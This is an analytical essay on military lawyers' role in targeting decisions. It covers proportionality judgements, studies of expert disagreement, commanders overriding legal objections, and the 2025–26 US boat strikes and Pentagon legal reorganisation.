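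Legal training helps lawyers decide what to weigh for and against a strike. They count foreseeable deaths but not mere inconvenience, and a speculative military benefit cannot outweigh likely deaths. But even when the staff have listed everything correctly, legal training does not determine whether the benefit outweighs the harm. *Legal Perspective from the EUCOM Targeting Cell*, an account of legal advice at the US European Command, calls that final weighing subjective and says the lawyer can offer an opinion on it "just like anyone involved".

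The orders specify who must approve a strike, so the lawyer can answer that question much more firmly. The lawyer Michel Paradis gave Michigan Public (2023) a deliberately oversimplified example: a lieutenant could approve a strike with an estimate of one civilian casualty, a major one with ten, a colonel one with a hundred and a general one with a thousand. The real figures are classified. They set levels of approval and are not legal limits, so a strike expected to kill one civilian can still be disproportionate if the target has little military value. The level of approval required also depends on the estimate, so if the staff undercount the people in a building, the lawyer may apply the orders correctly and still send the decision to an officer too junior to make it.

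### How far experts agree on proportionality

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020), published in the *European Journal of International Law*, reports an experiment on how experts judge proportionality. The experiment tested whether they reach similar answers, whether their answers change when relevant facts change, and whether they resist bias.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* describes a survey of 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 members of the American public. The researchers gave them two wartime scenarios and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

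The academics and officers understood the principle and, unlike the public, responded well to the relevant facts. But neither group came reasonably close to agreeing among themselves. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian casualties than American officers. In both groups, Americans and non-Americans also differed considerably in how much they agreed among themselves.

Suppose one adviser would accept up to five civilian deaths to destroy the depot and another would accept up to twenty. The two will agree if the estimate is two or fifty, but if it is ten, the advice depends on who is on shift. The experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust legal advice on proportionality when the estimate is in the middle of the range, and much less reason when it is very low or very high.

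A real operations room might narrow the gap. Laurie Blank, Geoffrey Corn and Eric Jensen criticised a different survey on collateral damage for giving people scenarios without context, as Just Security's *“Proportionate” Collateral Damage and Why We Should Care About What Civilians Think* recounts. Their objection has some force here too, because advisers in one headquarters share the commander's guidance and remember earlier decisions. However, they might agree because they have adopted the same local habit, which would make their advice more consistent but not more accurate.

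*In Bello Proportionality* (2022), a follow-up article on the experiment, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. That seems right if the guidance sought is a number, but it is too broad a conclusion about legal review, much of which concerns identification, precautions and authority. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute argues that if experts cannot agree on the number, scrutiny should focus on the steps the military takes before an attack and on how it investigates the harm afterwards.

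Values probably explain some of the disagreement. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon asked legal experts, about a year before the 2014 Gaza war, to judge targeted killings. The experts considered the relevant facts, but their ideological preferences also strongly affected their judgments. The researchers found no sign that those preferences distorted how the experts processed the facts. So two lawyers could read the same target folder with equal care and still disagree about the strike.

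*Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law* (Broude and Levy, 2019) found that knowing the outcome of a military decision influenced how people judged it, although the law requires them to consider only what the decision-maker knew. Expertise reduced the effect somewhat, and people with operational experience may have been less prone to it than legal experts. This is a reason to be cautious about judging a legal adviser's work by the strikes that ended badly.

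No published experiment seems to test serving military lawyers as a separate group. *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis* (van Aaken and Sarel, 2022), the nearest recent work on legal professionals, concerns constitutional cases, not war. It found that a case's framing had little effect on administrative judges. Professional training may similarly protect military lawyers, but resisting a slanted description is a different skill from agreeing on how many deaths are too many.

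### Which answers a commander can rely on

A lawyer's answer is most reliable when another lawyer could check it against a document. Such answers include who may approve the strike, whether the rules of engagement forbid it, and whether the building is on the no-strike list. The legal test for a target is also written down, though it can be difficult to apply.

Whether the target meets the test depends mainly on facts that other people collect. A good lawyer can notice that a report is old or that nobody has looked behind the building, but cannot supply the missing information. The lawyer also relies on others for the damage estimate and for what another weapon could achieve. Honest advice is therefore conditional, for example that the strike is lawful if the militia is still using the building, and that the last evidence of this is from Tuesday. A commander who hears only "legal is content"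 does not learn of the condition, and so may see no reason to check again before firing.

A commander can expect a lawyer checking proportionality to catch a missing category of harm or an obviously excessive strike. In closer cases, an equally competent lawyer might reach a different judgement, so the commander would do well to ask for the reasoning and, if there is time, a second opinion.

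## How much a legal objection changes a commander's decision

Legal objections have stopped some strikes, and commanders have carried out others despite them. Nobody outside the armed forces knows how often either happens. The public evidence is mainly two interview studies and a few cases that became known because a strike killed civilians or a famous target escaped. The interviews suggest when commanders listen to lawyers, but they cannot show how many strikes the lawyers prevent.

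### What lawyers and commanders report

For *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield* (2010), Laura Dickinson interviewed more than twenty American judge advocates to learn how lawyers who work among troops can help them follow the law. She drew on organisational theory, which studies how an institution's structure and culture shape what its members do.

She concluded that lawyers appear to be most effective when they work closely with the operations staff, understand the rules and are committed to them, have their own legal hierarchy, and have some way to reward compliance or punish violations. A lawyer who attends planning meetings can hear about a doubtful target while there is still time to choose another, and one with a legal superior can turn to that person if a commander rejects the advice. Judge advocates also advise on discipline and courts-martial, so soldiers know that a lawyer's warning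 about a violation may have consequences.

The first condition can undermine the others. In *Military Necessity and the Cultures of Military Law* (2013), the legal philosopher David Luban discusses some of Dickinson's interviews with judge advocates, who thought it important to convince soldiers and officers that they shared a common culture. They also knew that a lawyer could identify too closely with a unit. Some criticised a colleague who "went native": he had been in combat with the members of his unit and did not report war crimes that some of them had committed.

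Dickinson warned that accounts like these may be self-serving. Lawyers have professional reasons to remember their advice as sound and their commanders as receptive. The effects of her four conditions are also hard to separate, because American judge advocates all serve under broadly similar arrangements. To test whether a separate legal hierarchy matters, for example, a researcher would need to compare them with lawyers who lack one.

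Jones's study of the American and Israeli militaries is larger, with more than 60 interviews, and includes people who received legal advice as well as people who gave it. Lawyers in both militaries repeatedly told him that commanders asked them "can we go ahead?" Jones points out in his Lieber Institute article that commanders who ask this are treating the lawyer as someone who can grant or refuse permission. One lawyer wrote that he was the judge and the commander "the jury and executioner". Another described himself to Jones as "the sole remaining impediment to a sentence of death".

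Jones's interviews support the claim that many commanders care what the lawyer says, but not his stronger inference that the law and the rules of engagement have an outsized and growing influence on them. A commander who asks whether a strike can go ahead may be willing to accept a "no", or may have already decided to strike and only want to hear "yes". Lawyers also told Jones that commanders who disliked their advice often told them to "stay in their lane".

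How much commanders listen to a lawyer also depends on personalities. Commanders have wide latitude in how they use lawyers, and some keep one beside them day and night while others prefer to send for one by pager. Many lawyers stressed the importance of getting along with the staff. They expanded their role by introducing themselves to specialists, requesting more intelligence and asking to attend meetings they had not been invited to. But a lawyer who depends on invitations has a reason to save objections for the worst cases, and perhaps to let some doubtful cases pass. The interviews do not measure this effect.

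Both studies rely on what people remembered and were willing to tell a civilian academic. Those memories could not be checked against a full record of the strikes that staff proposed.

### Two readings of the same law

A commander may follow every objection a military lawyer raises and still approve strikes that many lawyers outside the armed forces would call unlawful. Luban's explanation is that military lawyers start from military necessity, meaning what an armed force must do to defeat the enemy, and assume that the law must make room for it. Humanitarian lawyers, such as those at the ICRC or in human rights groups, start from human dignity and human rights. Luban calls the two groups "interpretive communities" and argues that they disagree about particular rules and about which sources could settle those disagreements.

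Humanitarian lawyers tend to treat the judgments of international courts as good evidence of what the law is, while military lawyers give more weight to what states do and agree to. In 2011 a United Nations tribunal convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, partly over the shelling of towns. A group of experts in operational law criticised the judgment, arguing among other things that the judges had second-guessed a decision that belonged to the commander and that only a tiny proportion of the shells were even alleged to be indiscriminate. The appeals judges overturned the conviction in 2012. A legal adviser who agreed with the first judgment would presumably have objected to artillery fire more often than one who agreed with its critics.

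Military lawyers tend to describe their job as helping the mission. Luban quotes an Israeli military lawyer as saying, "Our job is to let the army operate", and adds that American judge advocates repeatedly told Dickinson the same thing. This attitude probably makes commanders more willing to listen, but it may also lead an adviser to resolve a doubtful point in the commander's favour without raising an objection.

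Luban argues that military lawyers should try to accommodate civilian perspectives, because even on the military's own terms, civilians' interests belong in any assessment of what is necessary. He does not want these lawyers to adopt the humanitarian view wholesale. Elsewhere he has proposed a rule of thumb for all lawyers, that their advice should be more or less the same as if the client wanted the opposite result. Before a strike, an adviser could apply this by asking whether they would find the identification good enough if the commander were hoping to call the strike off.

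The rule guards against wishful reading, but it does not remove the difference between the two cultures. A military lawyer could honestly pass the test and still accept a strike that a humanitarian lawyer would reject. How well lawyers check targeting decisions therefore depends on how demanding they are as well as how often commanders obey them.

### A convoy struck and a lawyer removed

The clearest known case of a commander going ahead against legal advice comes from Jones's book *The War Lawyers* (2020), which he summarises in the Lieber Institute article. A commander in Afghanistan wanted to strike a convoy. The legal adviser told Jones he had made it "crystal clear" that the strike should not happen, because nobody had positively identified the target and children were present. The commander went ahead anyway, and the vehicles turned out to be carrying civilians who were taking no part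 in the fighting.

The lack of positive identification was the stronger of the two grounds for the objection, because it meant there was no lawful target to weigh against the risk to the children. The children's presence alone would have called for a judgement about proportionality, on which another lawyer might have disagreed. If the adviser's account is accurate, the objection failed even though it was about as firm as a legal objection can be.

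The adviser gave this account himself, after everybody knew how the strike had ended. People who warned against a disaster may remember their warning as clearer than it was. The commander might say that he heard a doubt about the evidence and had other reports that seemed to answer it. Still, the case shows that a clear objection does not always stop an American strike.

Jones also describes a lawyer in the Gulf War of 1990–91 whom a prominent air force planner had removed from the targeting cell after "a clash of personalities". The clash may have been about law, manners or both, so the case is weak evidence that the planner was punishing an objection. It does show how much a lawyer's place in the cell could depend on the people there. Removing a lawyer can affect more strikes than overruling a single objection, because if nobody takes over the work, later strikes go ahead without legal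 advice and leave no record of an overruled objection.

### The night of 7 October 2001

The best-known story of a lawyer holding back an American strike is from the first night of the war in Afghanistan. A CIA-controlled Predator drone followed a convoy thought to be carrying Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader, into Kandahar. General Tommy Franks, the head of US Central Command, watched the video in Tampa, Florida. Omar's party went into a building that American jets were available to bomb, but the drone instead fired a missile at a vehicle outside, and Omar escaped.

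The journalist Seymour Hersh broke the story in *The New Yorker* a week later, writing that Franks declined to fire because his judge advocate did not like the strike. On CNN's *America Strikes Back* (2001), however, Hersh said that Franks was cautious and had told his lawyer, in effect, that they should be more careful, make sure they had the right man and avoid collateral damage. The presenter took this to mean that the decision was a legal one, but in this version the caution started with Franks. Hersh also acknowledged that the exact sequence of events was unclear, according to Dawn's *US missed chance to kill Omar* (2001).

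The lawyer has a larger role in another version, which Alderman (2021) retells from Andrew Cockburn's book *Kill Chain* in *"Kill TV," decision science, AI, and the Kill Web*. A lawyer standing beside Franks called the convoy a valid target while it was on the road. When the passengers went into a mosque, he said the target was no longer valid, and Franks had the drone hit a vehicle outside. The survivors drove to another building. Franks got permission from Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, who had called President Bush. A CIA officer then warned that this building looked like a mosque too. Franks reviewed the video, disagreed and ordered the jets to bomb it, and the lawyer told him, "You're still good."

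Alderman writes a trade blog and was retelling a book, so his dialogue deserves little weight. If his outline of events is right, the lawyer's objection applied to only one building for a few minutes, and it changed how Franks attacked but did not stop the attack.

Two more detailed accounts of that night do not mention a lawyer's objection. Whittle (2014), in *How We Missed Mullah Omar*, reports that Bush and Rumsfeld had told Franks before the war that they considered collateral damage a strategic issue. They feared that dead civilians or damaged mosques would make the campaign look like a war on Muslims. Planners had already decided not to bomb Omar's compound earlier that night for fear of killing innocent people. Franks kept the decision about the building in Kandahar for himself, which surprised an air force general who thought it belonged to the air commander.

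Woods (2015), in *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike*, blames a confused chain of command. Central Command, the CIA and the air force headquarters in Saudi Arabia all had a part in the operation, and the officers supposed to be running the air war learned about the missile only when they heard someone being cleared to fire over the radio. The Intercept (2015), summarising Woods's research, reports that nobody is sure exactly who ordered the shot.

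Franks therefore had several reasons to hold back the bombers: uncertainty about who was in the building, the risk to civilians, the instructions from Washington and possibly his lawyer's advice. Even a recording of the lawyer saying "no" would not prove that the objection changed the outcome, because Franks might have followed his instructions and spared a mosque anyway. The evidence about this strike is too contradictory to show whether he would have decided differently without the advice.

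### An objection after the fact

A lawyer can also object after a strike. In March 2019 American aircraft bombed a group of people near Baghuz, the last pocket of Islamic State territory in Syria. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer at the air operations centre in Qatar, had asked for the evidence to be kept and reported the strike to Air Force investigators as a possible war crime. He later took the matter to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

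The Pentagon then ordered a new review under an Army general, Michael Garrett. In 2022 the review concluded that the strike had violated neither the law of armed conflict nor the rules of engagement, rejecting Korsak's most serious concern, but it criticised how the military had reported and investigated the deaths. Korsak's report could not save anybody at Baghuz, but without his persistence the Pentagon would probably not have ordered the new review, and the failures in reporting might have stayed hidden.

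### Why there is no success rate

These cases cannot be used to calculate the percentage of legal objections that commanders heed, because outsiders usually see no sign of an objection heeded before a strike. There are no deaths or damage to investigate, and the target folder and discussions about it stay classified. The cases that do become public tend to involve someone like Mullah Omar, whose escape made officials angry enough to talk to reporters.

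Objections that commanders ignore are somewhat more visible, but only when the strike goes badly. If the convoy in Afghanistan had been full of armed insurgents, the lawyer might never have mentioned it to Jones, and the commander might have remembered the lawyer as too cautious.

Publicly known cases of commanders ignoring lawyers do not show how often commanders follow legal advice. Suppose lawyers at two headquarters each object to 50 strikes in a year. One commander cancels 49 of them (98 per cent) and the other cancels ten (20 per cent). At each headquarters, one strike that goes ahead despite an objection kills a family, and journalists find out about it. Each headquarters then has one publicly known case of a commander ignoring a lawyer.

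An internal log would help, if it recorded each objection, the reason for it and what the commander did next. Israel's target cards could provide part of such a count for deliberate targeting. But even a complete log would leave out much of a lawyer's influence:

- **Changes to the plan.** A lawyer asks whether a smaller bomb would do, the weapons specialists say yes, and the commander approves the revised strike. Nobody has objected to anything, but several people may be alive because of the question.
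- **Strikes that nobody proposes.** Staff who know that the lawyer will ask how old the imagery is may drop a weak target before it reaches the lawyer. The better this works, the fewer objections appear in the log.
- **Objections that nobody makes.** A lawyer who expects the commander to ignore an objection, or who fears losing a seat in the meeting, may keep quiet. A log with few entries could therefore come from a very careful headquarters or from one where the lawyer has given up.

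The last two would look the same in the records, so a researcher could conclude little from a low number of objections alone. The researcher would also have to examine the approved strikes and ask independent lawyers whether they would have objected to any of them.

Interviews can recover some of what the log would miss. Luban cites Amichai Cohen's study of the Israeli military's international law department, which describes "courageous young lawyers" who stood up to over-eager commanders and halted some illegal operations. Like the Winograd Commission's findings on the 2006 Lebanon war, it shows that objections sometimes work against a commander who wants to act. Neither source gives the share of objections that worked, and people who stopped an illegal operation have good reason to tell an interviewer about it.

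Leaks are unrepresentative because they tend to concern controversies such as the American boat strikes of 2025. Serving lawyers also have careers to protect, especially since the Pentagon dismissed senior military lawyers that year.

### Does legal approval make killing easier?

Some critics worry more about the effect of a lawyer's approval than about whether commanders heed objections. Chris af Jochnick and Roger Normand argued in *The Legitimation of Violence* (1994) that the laws of war have done more to legitimise violence than to restrain it. Applied to a targeting cell, the argument is that a commander's unease about killing is itself a restraint. An uneasy commander may wait, ask for another look or decide that the target is not worth it, but once the lawyer says that the strike is lawful, the unease goes away and the commander fires.

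One senior US Air Force lawyer told Jones in an interview that he felt "more like a chaplain than a lawyer", because commanders wanted moral absolution from him as well as legal advice. Another said that legal support was a vital part of getting people to kill others on behalf of the state. Legal advice can also give commanders more freedom to use force. After Vietnam, for example, American lawyers corrected commanders who thought the law was stricter than it was.

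A lawyer's approval answers a legal question, but it may also relieve a commander of doubts that it doesn't address, such as whether an informant was lying or whether killing the target would achieve anything. If the lawyer assumed that the informant was right, the approval is no reason to believe him. Even if the lawyer attached conditions, a commander under strain may remember only the approval.

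Defenders of legal advice can reply that a lawyer cannot have the authority to halt a strike without also lending some authority to the strikes he approves. The lawyer who told Jones that his advice had "almost divine power" was describing how it could make commanders hesitate or depart from their own intuition. If commanders saw legal review as a formality, a lawyer's approval would not ease their consciences, but his refusal would not stop them either.

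The reply is right about where the authority comes from, but it does not show that the restraint outweighs the encouragement. If a lawyer approves 95 of 100 strikes and objects to the rest, commanders may feel reassured far more often than restrained. But most of the approved strikes might have happened anyway, and the other five might have been the worst of the hundred. The net effect depends on how many of the approved strikes commanders would have abandoned without the lawyer's reassurance, and whether they should have.

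A lawyer's reassurance matters most to a commander who is hesitating, while an objection matters most to one who is determined to strike, like the commander in Afghanistan. The worst outcome would be for lawyers to embolden hesitant commanders without restraining determined ones. Cohen's Israeli lawyers did halt over-eager commanders, which is evidence that this does not always happen. Neither Dickinson nor Jones compared commanders who had a lawyer with similar commanders who did not, so their studies cannot show whether legal advice reduces the number of people killed.

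## Independence, and what happens when superiors disagree

A commander determined to strike can ignore a lawyer's objection. Less openly, the commander can leave the lawyer out of the meeting, have the lawyer moved to another post, or get a different answer from someone more senior. To be independent, a lawyer needs protection against all of these.

To be independent, a military lawyer must be free to give unwelcome advice, which means that nobody may dictate the lawyer's conclusion or punish the lawyer for reaching it. A separate legal reporting chain gives the lawyer someone to appeal to when the commander disagrees. The person who receives the advice should not control the lawyer's promotion, because people tend to be less frank with someone who evaluates them. The lawyer also needs access to the decision before the strike, while advice can still change it.

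A lawyer can have some forms of independence without others. During the Gulf War, an air force planner had a lawyer removed from the targeting cell, though nobody had told the lawyer what to conclude. Israel's chief military lawyer had her own reporting chain, and her opinions formally bound the army, yet the chief of staff reportedly met his generals about Gaza City without her.

### What American law protects

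Much of the protection for American military lawyers' independence dates from a dispute about torture. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, lawyers in the Justice Department and the White House advised that torturing detainees was legal. Several of the services' top military lawyers, the Judge Advocates General, warned against it. They were two-star officers, often too junior for important meetings, according to *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (West, 2026), a paper for the non-profit Protect Democracy. One defence official said of a two-star at such a meeting, "you're against the wall. You're not at the table."

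Congress responded by prohibiting interference with military lawyers' advice. In 2008 it also raised the Judge Advocates General to three stars. Each service has its own non-interference provision in Title 10 of the United States Code. The Navy's is section 8088, under which "No officer or employee of the Department of Defense may interfere" with the Judge Advocate General's independent legal advice to the Secretary of the Navy and the Chief of Naval Operations, or with the independent legal advice that judge advocates in military units give to commanders.

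The provision protects a lawyer's freedom to advise, but not much else. A commander does not have to ask for advice, show the lawyer the order or follow the advice. The provision restricts people in the Defense Department, but not the President, the White House staff or the Attorney General. It also gives the lawyer no explicit job security. Dismissing a lawyer for unwelcome advice might count as interference, but someone would have to prove that this was the motive. Just Security's *The Caribbean Strikes and the Collapse of Legal Oversight*, by two former government lawyers, argues that the dismissals of 2025 probably did count as interference.

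The top military lawyers' rank is less secure than it was in 2008. In the defence act for 2017, Congress dropped the requirement that they hold three-star rank, as part of a general effort to reduce the number of generals and admirals. They kept the rank in practice until 2025.

### Two questions about the boats

In September 2025 the United States began attacking boats it suspected of carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and then also in the eastern Pacific. The attacks had killed more than 200 people by mid-2026, according to the International Bar Association's *US presidency*. They have continued, and one on 30 November 2026 killed six people, as Ceder (2026) reports in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*.

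The boat strikes raise the question of whether the law of armed conflict applies at all, which comes before the usual questions in a strike cell. The administration says that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels, which would let it target their members. If there is no such conflict, the crews are criminal suspects, and the military may not kill them unless they pose an imminent threat of violence. Maurer (2025), a former judge advocate, argues in *Are Military Lawyers Being Sidelined?* that the administration's early defence of the strikes skipped this question by asserting that they complied with the laws of war. Most outside experts share his view that there was no armed conflict.

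A strike-cell lawyer does not normally settle that question. In the usual procedure, as Just Security describes it, the regional command drafts a concept of operations that sets out the mission and the forces involved. A group of senior lawyers then reviews it for the National Security Council, asking whether the President has the authority to use force and whether international law allows it. These lawyers come from the Defense, State and Justice Departments, the intelligence agencies and the office of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Military lawyers review the orders before and after they go down the chain of command. US Southern Command in Miami is the regional command for the Caribbean, so its senior lawyer should have seen the plan early.

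### The reported objection in August

NBC News, citing six sources, reported that Southern Command's senior lawyer raised concerns about strikes on alleged drug boats in August 2025, before the first strike. He feared that the strikes could amount to extrajudicial killings and legally expose the service members who took part, according to The Independent's *Top military lawyer raised concerns about Trump's 'drug boat' strikes*. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ overrules lawyer who warned boat strikes could 'legally expose' military* adds that he was overruled by officials in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal opinions the rest of the executive branch normally treats as binding.

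If the reports are right, this was close to a legal objection in the strict sense, and it concerned a whole campaign rather than a single target. But the six sources are anonymous, and nobody has published the lawyer's advice.

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, "categorically" denied that any Pentagon lawyers "with knowledge of these operations", including those at Southern Command, had raised concerns "to any attorneys in the chain of command" about the legality of "the strikes conducted thus far". He said the lawyers knew the operations were on firm legal ground. Read literally, his denial and the NBC report could both be true, because the lawyer might have warned his commander and not another attorney, and in August there was only a plan and no strikes yet. But Parnell may have meant a flat denial and worded it clumsily.

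Charles Young, formerly the Defense Department's acting general counsel, told a Senate committee in October 2025 that an interagency group of lawyers had produced the legal justification. He said the chairman's uniformed lawyers were "part of that decision", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification*. His account is evidence that some military lawyers had access, but it does not contradict the story about Southern Command, whose lawyers are a different group.

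The remaining accounts come from unnamed people and conflict. An administration official told *The Washington Post* that there was no dissent among Pentagon lawyers or on an eight-member interagency legal panel. The same *Post* story, which Just Security summarises in an article on lawyers' professional duties, reports that government attorneys who raised concerns later lost their posts. Sources told The Intercept (2025) that senior government attorneys had questioned the strikes long before they began. There was probably some dissent, since several news organisations have reported it, though they may have relied on some of the same people.

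The administration asked for the Justice Department's opinion in July, and the office concluded that troops who took part would not face prosecution, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ memo says US troops safe from prosecution over smuggling boat strikes*. Yet government officials told The Intercept, for *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*, that nobody signed the opinion until days after 2 September. If both reports are accurate, officials overruled the Southern Command lawyer on the basis of an opinion that was still a draft or existed only in conversation. Lawyers can reach a firm view before they sign an opinion, but this timing would also fit a decision to strike that was justified afterwards.

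The opinion also weakens the threat of prosecution that an adviser without a veto relies on. But it would not bind foreign courts, and a later administration might withdraw it.

### The second strike of 2 September

The second strike on the first boat killed two shipwrecked survivors. The lawyer in the operations centre did not have to challenge the Justice Department's theory to object to it, because attacking shipwrecked people is illegal even in an armed conflict.

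She also had access to Admiral Frank Bradley, who ordered the strike. Special Operations Command has confirmed on the record that he told lawmakers he "sought advice from his lawyer and then made a decision". According to The Intercept's government sources, she was present at Fort Bragg for the whole operation, and about 45 minutes passed between the first strike and the second, which is a long time to think in a dynamic strike.

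Her answer is not public. An anonymous lawmaker who attended a classified briefing told The Intercept that Bradley said the lawyer had called the follow-up strike lawful and that nobody dissented after some initial debate. This account is secondhand, and Bradley, as the commander, has an obvious interest in it. The command refused to make her available or discuss her advice. Former colleagues, who were not there, praised her judgement and doubted that she would have approved the strike.

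If she approved the strike, her advice was wrong on a fairly clear point. Legal experts told PBS News that such a strike would have been a crime (*What the law says about killing survivors of a boat strike*). More independence would not necessarily have helped, unless the pressure of the campaign had affected her judgement. If she objected, Bradley went ahead against her advice and then left lawmakers with the impression that he had followed it. Or her advice may have been conditional, for instance that the men were lawful targets only if they were still fighting. According to an official familiar with his thinking, Bradley did not see the men's waving as a "two-arm surrender". That would be a strange reason to fire, because shipwrecked people do not have to surrender to be protected.

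In October, American forces rescued two survivors of another attack and sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador. One official told The Intercept that this proved the military knew the September strike was wrong. The rescue may instead mean that someone had clarified the instructions, perhaps on legal advice.

A braver lawyer in that room would still have worked within limits that others had set. Officials told The Intercept that the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, was the target engagement authority and had signed the campaign order in August. Pentagon briefers said that forces needed only to show a link to a designated group or an affiliate, and did not have to identify everyone aboard. Just Security has also raised the possibility that superiors told military lawyers to answer only specific questions and treat the others as resolved, in which case a lawyer could give honest advice on every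 boat without saying whether the campaign was legal.

### Who has the last word on the law

In the boat campaign, the usual route of appeal to a more senior lawyer led to the Justice Department. Executive Order 14215, which President Trump signed on 18 February 2025, makes explicit that the President and the Attorney General have the final say. Under section 7, their legal opinions are "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". No employee may advance a contrary view "as the position of the United States" unless the President, or the Attorney General in writing, permits it.

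Any government needs a way to settle disagreements between its lawyers, and the Office of Legal Counsel had that role long before 2025. Maurer accepts that the Attorney General's reading of the law can normally be presumed reasonable, but he objects that military lawyers could not contest an unreasonable one. If the President ordered special forces to abduct a drug boss's teenage daughter, Maurer argues, the Attorney General would only have to declare the order lawful and the mission's legal adviser could no longer say otherwise.

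A narrower reading of the executive order would let a judge advocate tell a commander in private, "I think this is unlawful, but the Attorney General disagrees", because that is a professional opinion and not a statement of the United States' position. On that reading, the order can coexist with the statutes that protect independent advice, which a president cannot repeal by executive order. But the word "controlling" supports a broader reading, since advising commanders is one of a judge advocate's official duties. Neither Maurer nor Just Security cites a case in which anyone used the order to silence a military lawyer, though a major who is unsure which reading the Pentagon prefers may still say less.

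Subordinates still have a duty to refuse a clearly illegal order, but the executive order makes it harder for them to find a lawyer who will call such an order illegal.

### The dismissals and the reorganisation

A few days after Trump signed the order, Hegseth dismissed the Judge Advocates General of the Army and the Air Force. West and Just Security both count two dismissals, but some reports say there were three, and Defense One's *Hegseth orders 'ruthless' review of JAGs* gives both numbers. The difference probably comes from the Navy, where the post was already vacant and an acting officer was doing the job.

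Neither officer advised on individual strikes, so any effect on targeting would come from the example set by their removal and from their successors, who run the corps where all other military lawyers make their careers. Hegseth explained the dismissals by calling the officers potential "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". According to Just Security, CNN later reported that the Army's top lawyer had questioned the legality of some administration policies before he lost the job. The new heads of all three corps took over as two-star officers.

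In March 2026 Hegseth ordered a "ruthless, no-excuses review" of the military's legal offices. His memorandum, *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (Department of War, 2026), recommends that civilian general counsels, who are political appointees, take contracts, real estate, patents and lawsuits in federal courts, and that judge advocates keep military justice and operational law, including the law of armed conflict.

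On paper, the memorandum is more favorable to independence than the speeches around it. Any change must preserve the Judge Advocates General's statutory "roles, functions, and independence", and they would issue "dispositive" opinions on military subjects, in coordination with the general counsels. The choice of who rates a judge advocate's performance would have to reflect the corps' control over legal work, which could make lawyers less dependent on the commanders they advise. The memorandum also allows a Judge Advocate General to be considered for three-star rank again. However, "dispositive" can hardly mean final while the Attorney General's opinions control the whole executive branch, and a reporting chain run by lawyers offers little protection if the Secretary dismisses those at the top.

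The services had 45 days to report and six months to make the changes. At least one service sent in its plan in April, according to Defense One's *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system*. Just Security noted that the first deadline then passed with no published results.

In May, Hegseth announced a second review, by a panel under the department's general counsel, Earl Matthews. He said in a video that it was "not about tearing anything down", according to STARRS's transcript, *Secretary Hegseth announces department wide review of the military legal system*. The year before, he had disbanded an independent panel of 13 experts that reported to Congress, according to Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026). The new panel reports to him and will issue interim reports on particular issues but no single final report, so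 Congress may find it hard to tell what it has concluded. Semblen's *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System* (2026) reproduces a headline from the department's news service that still described a review of the military legal system as "forthcoming" on 4 November 2026.

According to *Top Air Force JAG Rescinds 55 Years of Legal Opinions* (Savage, 2026), the Air Force's new Judge Advocate General withdrew all of his predecessors' opinions and policy memoranda in October 2026 and told Air Force lawyers not to rely on them. Many of those opinions probably had nothing to do with targeting. But without them, a captain who disagrees with a colonel may have only a personal view to offer, which is weaker than showing that the corps has given the same answer since 1985.

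### Obstacles or deterrence?

Hegseth's remark about roadblocks reflects the democratic argument that, because voters elect the president and not military lawyers, an officer who dislikes a policy should not be able to block it by presenting that dislike as a legal objection.

By 2026 Hegseth was arguing mainly about efficiency. He complained that legal offices had grown "bloated" and that judge advocates were doing civilian work when commanders needed them in the field (Olay, 2026, *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations*). He asked for "agile, independent, dead-on legal advice that enables decisive action". Aaron Brynildson, a former judge advocate who now teaches law, told Defense One that he agreed with Hegseth about the civilian work, but hoped the Pentagon would keep the same number of lawyers and place them closer to commanders.

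Hegseth's own decisions make the efficiency argument harder to believe. In August 2025 he authorised up to 600 judge advocates to serve as temporary immigration judges, when the Air Force had about 1,240 judge advocates and the Navy about 1,030. Others went to prosecute civilians for the Justice Department, and one told a federal court that he had received nearly 130 cases in a month. Reports of how many lawyers have moved vary from dozens (Novelly, *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*, 2026) to roughly 600 (Ioanes, *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*, 2026). Republican lawmakers removed a proposed limit on the practice in June 2026. Later that month senators from both parties backed an investigation of it (Novelly, *Pentagon's use of JAGs in civilian roles would be probed*, 2026).

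Critics argue that Hegseth is deterring dissent. West thinks every judge advocate learned from the dismissals that unwelcome advice could end their career, and that some will now "swallow their objections". Sean Timmons, quoted in Federal News Network's *DoD launches review of legal offices* (2026), believes the review is meant to push experienced lawyers into retirement. Steve Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer, told Defense One that serving judge advocates say nobody asks for their views on the boat strikes or the war with Iran, and that they receive finished legal opinions with instructions to carry them out.

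Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Critics have pointed to the early retirement of Brigadier General Eric Widmar, the chairman's legal adviser, who is leaving nearly a year ahead of schedule. *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* (Rutledge, 2026) reports that he gave personal reasons, which may be true. Reassignments are ambiguous too. Huntley told The Intercept that a judge advocate whom the commander sees as always saying no would typically move to another job. Commanders need advisers they trust, and some lawyers are needlessly obstructive, but if the campaign is illegal, a lawyer who keeps saying no is giving correct advice.

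Personnel records would help to decide between Hegseth and his critics, whereas both sides would expect reorganised offices and unhappy lawyers. If lawyers who object leave their posts sooner than colleagues with similar records who approve, superiors are punishing dissent, whatever reasons they give. If the aim is better support for operations, more judge advocates should be working in operational headquarters by 2027 and fewer in immigration courts.

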